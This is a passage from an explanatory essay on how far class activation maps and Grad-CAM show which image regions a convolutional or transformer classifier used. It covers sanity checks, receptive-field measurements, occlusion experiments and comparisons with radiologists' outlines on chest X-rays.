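Users of Grad-CAM often defend it by citing Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The paper proposed two tests of whether an explanation depends on what a network has learned:

- The parameter test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, usually starting at the output and working back towards the input. The explanations should change substantially.
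- The label test trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels. Its explanations should differ from those of the network with the correct labels.

Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies it by a Grad-CAM map. Their images barely changed when the network's weights were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in a picture without using any network. A method with this fault cannot show what a particular network has learned, however convincing its images look.

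Passing the parameter randomization test is a much weaker result. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. CAM's formula shows why. If randomization changed the weights for "cat" from 2 and 0.5 to −1 and 3, the original weights for "dog", the new cat map would be the old dog map. When a method multiplies feature maps by weights from the head, randomizing those weights will usually change its map, even if the method highlights the wrong cells.

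The main test network, Inception v3, also ended in average pooling and a linear head, so averaging the gradients at its last layer changes nothing. The ImageNet results therefore can't show whether averaging is harmless in other networks. Adebayo and colleagues also tested small networks with more fully connected layers on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, but they checked only whether the maps changed. Grad-CAM can pass such a test and still highlight an area that the network can't use, as it did with the masked VGG.

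Grad-CAM's passing result depends on how one measures change. Structural similarity, one of the measures used, compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches. By this measure, Grad-CAM's maps on Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. This may be because enlarging a coarse grid always produces smooth blobs, which resemble one another even when they mark different places.

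*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed why these tests can't rank methods. Pure noise scores very well because two unrelated patterns of noise have almost no similarity. But an accurate explanation should stay partly the same when the later layers are randomized. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake remains irrelevant whatever random weights the later layers have.

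Binder and colleagues also found that failing the parameter test doesn't make a method useless. Guided Backpropagation did poorly on the test but clearly outperformed ordinary gradients when they replaced the highlighted regions with blurred patches and measured the effect on the prediction. Adebayo and colleagues presented their work as a step towards better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

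Papers in 2026 still use the tests to justify Grad-CAM. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) introduces Grad-CAM as one of three explanation methods and mentions that it passes the tests. *AgroVisNet* (2026), which describes a classifier for crop leaf diseases, repeats the parameter test on its own network. Randomization made the Grad-CAM maps nearly uniform, and the paper concludes that the original maps' focus on the leaf came from the learned weights. That conclusion is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the highlighted parts of the leaf were the ones that raised the score.

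A more relevant check for someone who wants to keep a network like VGG unchanged is to compute HiResCAM from the same gradients and compare its map with Grad-CAM's. A large difference means that Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradients has changed the explanation. Close agreement makes that error unlikely, but because VGG has three fully connected layers, both maps could still miss something the network used.

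## Does a bright region mean the network used those pixels?

On a GAP-linear network, a CAM map shows exactly how much each grid cell contributed to the class score, and the cell values average to that score minus the bias. This guarantee doesn't extend to pixels, because a cell's activations come out of dozens of layers and can depend on parts of the picture far from the patch the heatmap colours.

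The guarantee would hold even if the cells were in the wrong places. If we added a step to the network from the worked example that swapped the left and right columns of every feature map just before pooling, the channel averages would stay the same, and so would the scores for every image. The cat map would change from [8, 0; 1, 1] to [0, 8; 1, 1], which still averages to 2.5, but a viewer would now look for the cat in the top right instead of the top left.

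Ordinary networks don't contain a step like this, but they could learn something similar. A 3 by 3 kernel whose only nonzero weight is off-centre moves a feature map by one cell. The training loss barely discourages such a shift, because it depends only on the average of each map. The cells stay roughly in place because each convolution reads only nearby positions, but this limit gets weaker with every layer.

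### How much of the picture affects one cell

The theoretical receptive field is the whole area that can influence a cell. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives a formula for its width in pixels:

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the kernel in layer $l$, and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$. Two 3 by 3 layers with a stride of 1 together cover a width of 5 pixels, and three cover 7. Because the strides multiply, late layers add the most width. At the end of ResNet-50, neighbouring cells are 32 pixels apart, so a 3 by 3 kernel adds 64 pixels.

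In a common version of ResNet-50, each cell of the 7 by 7 grid has a receptive field (the area of the input that can affect it) 427 pixels wide (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021, *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*). The usual input is only 224 pixels wide, so every pixel in the picture can affect the centre cell.

Most pixels in a cell's receptive field have little effect on it, though. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li et al., 2017) explains this by counting the paths from each pixel to the cell. For example, in one dimension, with three layers of kernels three positions wide and all weights equal to 1, the seven pixels in the receptive field reach the output through 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths. In two dimensions these numbers multiply, so the central pixel has 49 paths and a corner pixel has one. As the number of layers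 grows, the pattern approaches a bell curve, or Gaussian.

The area with a noticeable influence is called the effective receptive field. In theory, its width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the width of the theoretical receptive field grows linearly. Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet on street scenes. Its theoretical receptive field was 505 pixels wide, but its effective receptive field was about 100 pixels wide before training and about 150 afterwards.

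Kim, Choi and colleagues measured the effective receptive fields of ImageNet classifiers. They averaged the channels at the centre cell, computed the gradient with respect to every pixel, discarded negative values, and averaged the results over many bird photographs. They then fitted a Gaussian:

| Network | Theoretical width | Standard deviation of the Gaussian (horizontal, vertical) |
|---|---|---|
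| ResNet-18 | 435 pixels | 77, 74 pixels |
| ResNet-50 | 427 pixels | 65, 62 pixels |
| ResNet-101 | 971 pixels | 60, 61 pixels |
| ResNet-152 | 1,451 pixels | 61, 59 pixels |

For ResNet-50, one standard deviation is about two grid cells. If the fit is accurate, the 32 by 32 pixels directly beneath the centre cell account for only about 5 percent of the influence on it, and a square four cells wide accounts for a little over half. These are averages over all channels and many images, so a particular bright cell may depend on a smaller or larger area. Still, a bright cell is safer to read as evidence about its neighbourhood than about its own patch.

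The effective receptive field is much larger in some newer networks. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022), which introduced RepLKNet, measured the square that contains half of the influence on the central cell. On images 1,024 pixels wide, it covered 3.2 percent of the picture for ResNet-101 and 43.2 percent for a large RepLKNet. Yet in Yasuki and Taki's experiments, CAM located birds better on RepLKNet than on ResNet. A map can therefore fit an object well even if its cells depend on much more than the pixels beneath them.

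Stretching the grid also shifts the heatmap slightly. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* gives figures for its version of ResNet-50 that put the centre of the top left cell's receptive field about 2 pixels from the top and left edges of the picture. Software that divides the picture into equal squares puts it about 16 pixels from those edges. The heatmap is then nearly half a cell too far down and to the right, which matters little for a large dog but could matter for a small tumour.

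Even neighbouring pixels can differ greatly in influence. Kim, Choi and colleagues found that ResNets have a chequerboard of strong and weak pixels, which a smooth heatmap can't show. The pattern arises when a kernel of odd width moves two positions at a time, because it then covers some positions more often than others.

### Tracing a cell back to its pixels

*FAME* describes a way to find which pixels a particular cell depends on. The method starts with a photograph and makes small changes to its pixels, each time in the direction that brings the cell's activations closer to zero. After 500 steps, it subtracts the original picture from the altered one and blurs the difference. The cell was most sensitive to the pixels that changed most.

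For a photograph of a bear, some cells of ResNet-101 depended mainly on a small part of the animal, such as its head or ear, while others depended on a broad area that included the body and the background. In the shallowest of three face recognition networks, each cell corresponded to a fairly fixed local area. In the two deeper networks, cells in the top row of the grid depended on the middle of the face. The paper concludes that stretching a grid over a picture is unreliable, especially for deep networks.

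This evidence consists of cell-by-cell pictures for a few images. The paper doesn't measure how far or how often the cells' sensitive areas are displaced from their expected positions. It also scales each picture to its own maximum, which hides how strong the dependence is.

The claim about depth is also uncertain. Kim and colleagues found that the effective receptive field was no wider in ResNet-152 than in ResNet-50. This suggests that depth alone isn't the cause, but it doesn't directly contradict the findings on faces, because the study measured the centre cell of ordinary classifiers.

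Some displacement at the edges is unavoidable, because a top-row cell's receptive field extends past the picture into padding. With ResNet-50's standard deviation, the influence from inside the picture would be centred about 50 pixels below the edge, in the second row of cells. The displacement in the face networks may also have another cause. These networks don't pool their feature maps, so a cell in the corner can specialize in the middle of the face if the corner is uninformative.

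FAME can also skip the grid and directly change the pixels to lower a class score. In a test on ImageNet classifiers, the researchers removed the pixels each method marked brightest and measured how much the networks' performance fell. Higher scores are better. With 10 percent of the pixels removed, FAME scored 0.43 and Grad-CAM 0.27. With half removed, Grad-CAM was slightly ahead, at 2.26 against 2.17. This suggests that a stretched grid marks the broad region well but is worse at picking out the most important pixels within it. The test favours FAME, though, because FAME chooses pixels by how much changing them lowers the score. FAME was also nearly six times slower than Grad-CAM on pairs of faces.

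### Covering the object

If each cell depended only on the pixels beneath it, covering an object would have no effect on the background cells. Karjauv tested this by covering everything inside ImageNet's boxes and applying the classifier's head to each cell again. The table shows how often the right class was the top class in at least one background cell:

| Network | Object visible | Object covered | Fall in points |
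|---|---|---|---|
| MaxViT-B | 90.3% | 37.9% | 52.4 |
| Swin-B | 89.2% | 35.8% | 53.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 60.8% | 14.9% | 45.9 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55.3% | 24.6% | 30.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 55.2% | 34.7% | 20.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 34.5% | 28.7% | 5.8 |

In Swin and MaxViT, most of the background predictions disappeared when the object was removed, so attention had probably carried evidence from the object into the background tokens. A bright cell on the grass near a dog therefore doesn't show that the network detected anything dog-like there, even though CAM is exact on Swin.

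Karjauv contrasts the transformers with convolutional networks, whose cells are more closely tied to their surroundings. ResNet-50 fits that description, but ResNet-18 fell almost as far as Swin. Convolutional cells near an object often have part of it in their receptive fields, so their background predictions can also depend on the object.

Object cells, by contrast, hardly depended on the background. When Karjauv covered the background, the share of object cells with the right class changed by less than two percentage points in all five pretrained classifiers.

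Covering an object also distorts the test because it adds a flat, sharp-edged shape that was absent from the network's training images. In ResNet-50, the rate of background predictions for "jacamar", a tropical bird, rose from 33.3 to 71.8 percent when the bird was covered.

Karjauv investigated one such case, a photograph of a garden spider on its web. ResNet-50 classified the web cells as "spider web", but some of them switched to "garden spider" when a mask covered the spider. To test the obvious explanation, that the network associates webs with spiders, Karjauv used an image generator to remove the spider and fill in the web. The network then correctly classified the cells as "spider web", but they switched to "garden spider" again when the same mask covered the same place, even though the spider was gone. The colour of the mask made no difference.

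This is a single image, but it shows that a mask can create evidence for a class as well as remove it. So the predictions that remain after covering an object are probably a mixture of such errors and real context. For "basketball", Swin still predicted the right class in the background of 96 percent of images after the ball was removed, and Karjauv noticed that these predictions often coincided with players and the court.

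### Networks with small receptive fields

Building a network whose cells can't depend on distant pixels makes it clearer which pixels a bright region reflects. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduces such a network, BagNet, a variant of ResNet-50 that replaces many of the 3 by 3 kernels with 1 by 1 kernels, which don't enlarge the receptive field. BagNet scores small patches separately and combines the scores regardless of where the patches are.

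BagNet reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.6 percent on ImageNet with patches of 33 by 33 pixels, and did about as well as AlexNet with patches of 17 by 17 pixels. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 92.9 percent in the comparison by Kim, Choi and colleagues, so the restriction to 33 pixels lowered accuracy by about five points, a substantial loss. BagNet was still only one point below the accuracy of the original VGG in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

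A bright cell in BagNet's map depends only on its own patch, which covers about 2 percent of a 224 by 224 picture. This limit is strict, whereas the Gaussian of an ordinary ResNet only describes where most of the influence comes from. But BagNet can't recognize an arrangement of parts that are far apart, such as a head above a body. It also has to be trained as a new network, so it can't show which pixels an existing ResNet used.

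### A comparison with radiologists

Chest X-rays are a practical test because radiologists can outline the signs of disease. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) compared these outlines with Grad-CAM maps for 520 findings from Stanford Hospital. The brightest point of the map fell inside the outline for 57.5 percent of findings with DenseNet-121 and 38.1 percent with the transformer ViT-B/16. The point that radiologists marked as most representative fell inside the outline 88.8 percent of the time.

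The researchers tested Grad-CAM rather than CAM. DenseNet-121 ends in global average pooling and a linear layer, so both methods would have the same brightest cell if the researchers applied Grad-CAM to the last feature maps. Results also varied with the disease. In another set of X-rays, DenseNet-121's brightest point was inside the outline for 96.4 percent of enlarged hearts. The heart is large and always in roughly the same place, so the brightest point can land inside the outline without much precision.

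A peak outside the outline doesn't prove that the map is wrong. The network may have relied on something other than the disease, as it did with the watermarks in the horse photographs, or it may have used the right pixels through a neighbouring cell. A comparison with radiologists can't tell these possibilities apart.

*Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) tested CAM itself and measured faithfulness separately from localization. The researchers occluded each X-ray on a 16 by 16 grid and compared the changes in the class score with the maps from CAM and PACE, a method designed to locate disease. On all three networks, CAM's maps had a higher rank correlation with these changes than PACE's, by 0.047 to 0.069. The paper therefore recommends CAM for understanding a prediction and PACE for finding the affected region. The difference is small, and covering squares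 can distort an X-ray as it did the spider photograph, but the result supports using CAM to explain a classifier even when another method is better at localization.

The experts' marks are also an imperfect standard. In *CheXthought* (2026), pairs of annotators who marked the same chest X-rays had a mean IoU of only 0.60, so no map could agree closely with all of them.

Some medical results are much better. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a mean IoU of 0.72 between Grad-CAM maps and radiologists' outlines on 912 lung scans. The three radiologists' accuracy also rose from 96.7 to 99.9 percent when they saw the heatmaps. But they had already read the same scans without the heatmaps, so part of the improvement may have come from seeing the scans twice.

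### What an exact map leaves out

Even if a map is exact, its cells are well aligned, and it marks the same patch of lung as a radiologist, it doesn't show which property of the patch mattered. The network may have responded to the density of the tissue, its texture, or a tube that doctors inserted to treat the disease. Two networks could produce the same map for different reasons, and only one of them might work at another hospital.

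Innani and colleagues distinguish between whether a highlighted region influences the prediction and whether the explanation makes medical sense to a pathologist. Heatmaps tend to blur this distinction. A map that highlights the edge of a microscope slide could correctly show what influenced the prediction and still reveal nothing useful about the tissue. To find out which property affected the prediction, they point to concept-based methods, which test whether a network responds to structures that pathologists have names for, such as dead tissue or a particular arrangement of glands.

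CAM also doesn't explain how the network computed its features. It shows only how the head combined the last feature maps. For the masked spider photograph, a CAM map for "garden spider" would show which web cells supported that class, but not why the mask had this effect. Karjauv left that question open, even with access to the whole network.

Finally, a map gives only limited information about what would have changed the decision. In the worked example, the two maps are enough to calculate that setting both channels to zero in the top left cell would lower the cat score from 2.5 to 0.5 and raise the dog score from 2 to 3, which would switch the prediction to "dog". But no simple edit to the photograph would make the same change, because covering the pixels under the cell would also affect neighbouring cells and add the edges of the cover to the image. The maps also can't be used to predict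 the network's output if the cat had been a different colour. Finding that out would require changing the picture and running the network again.
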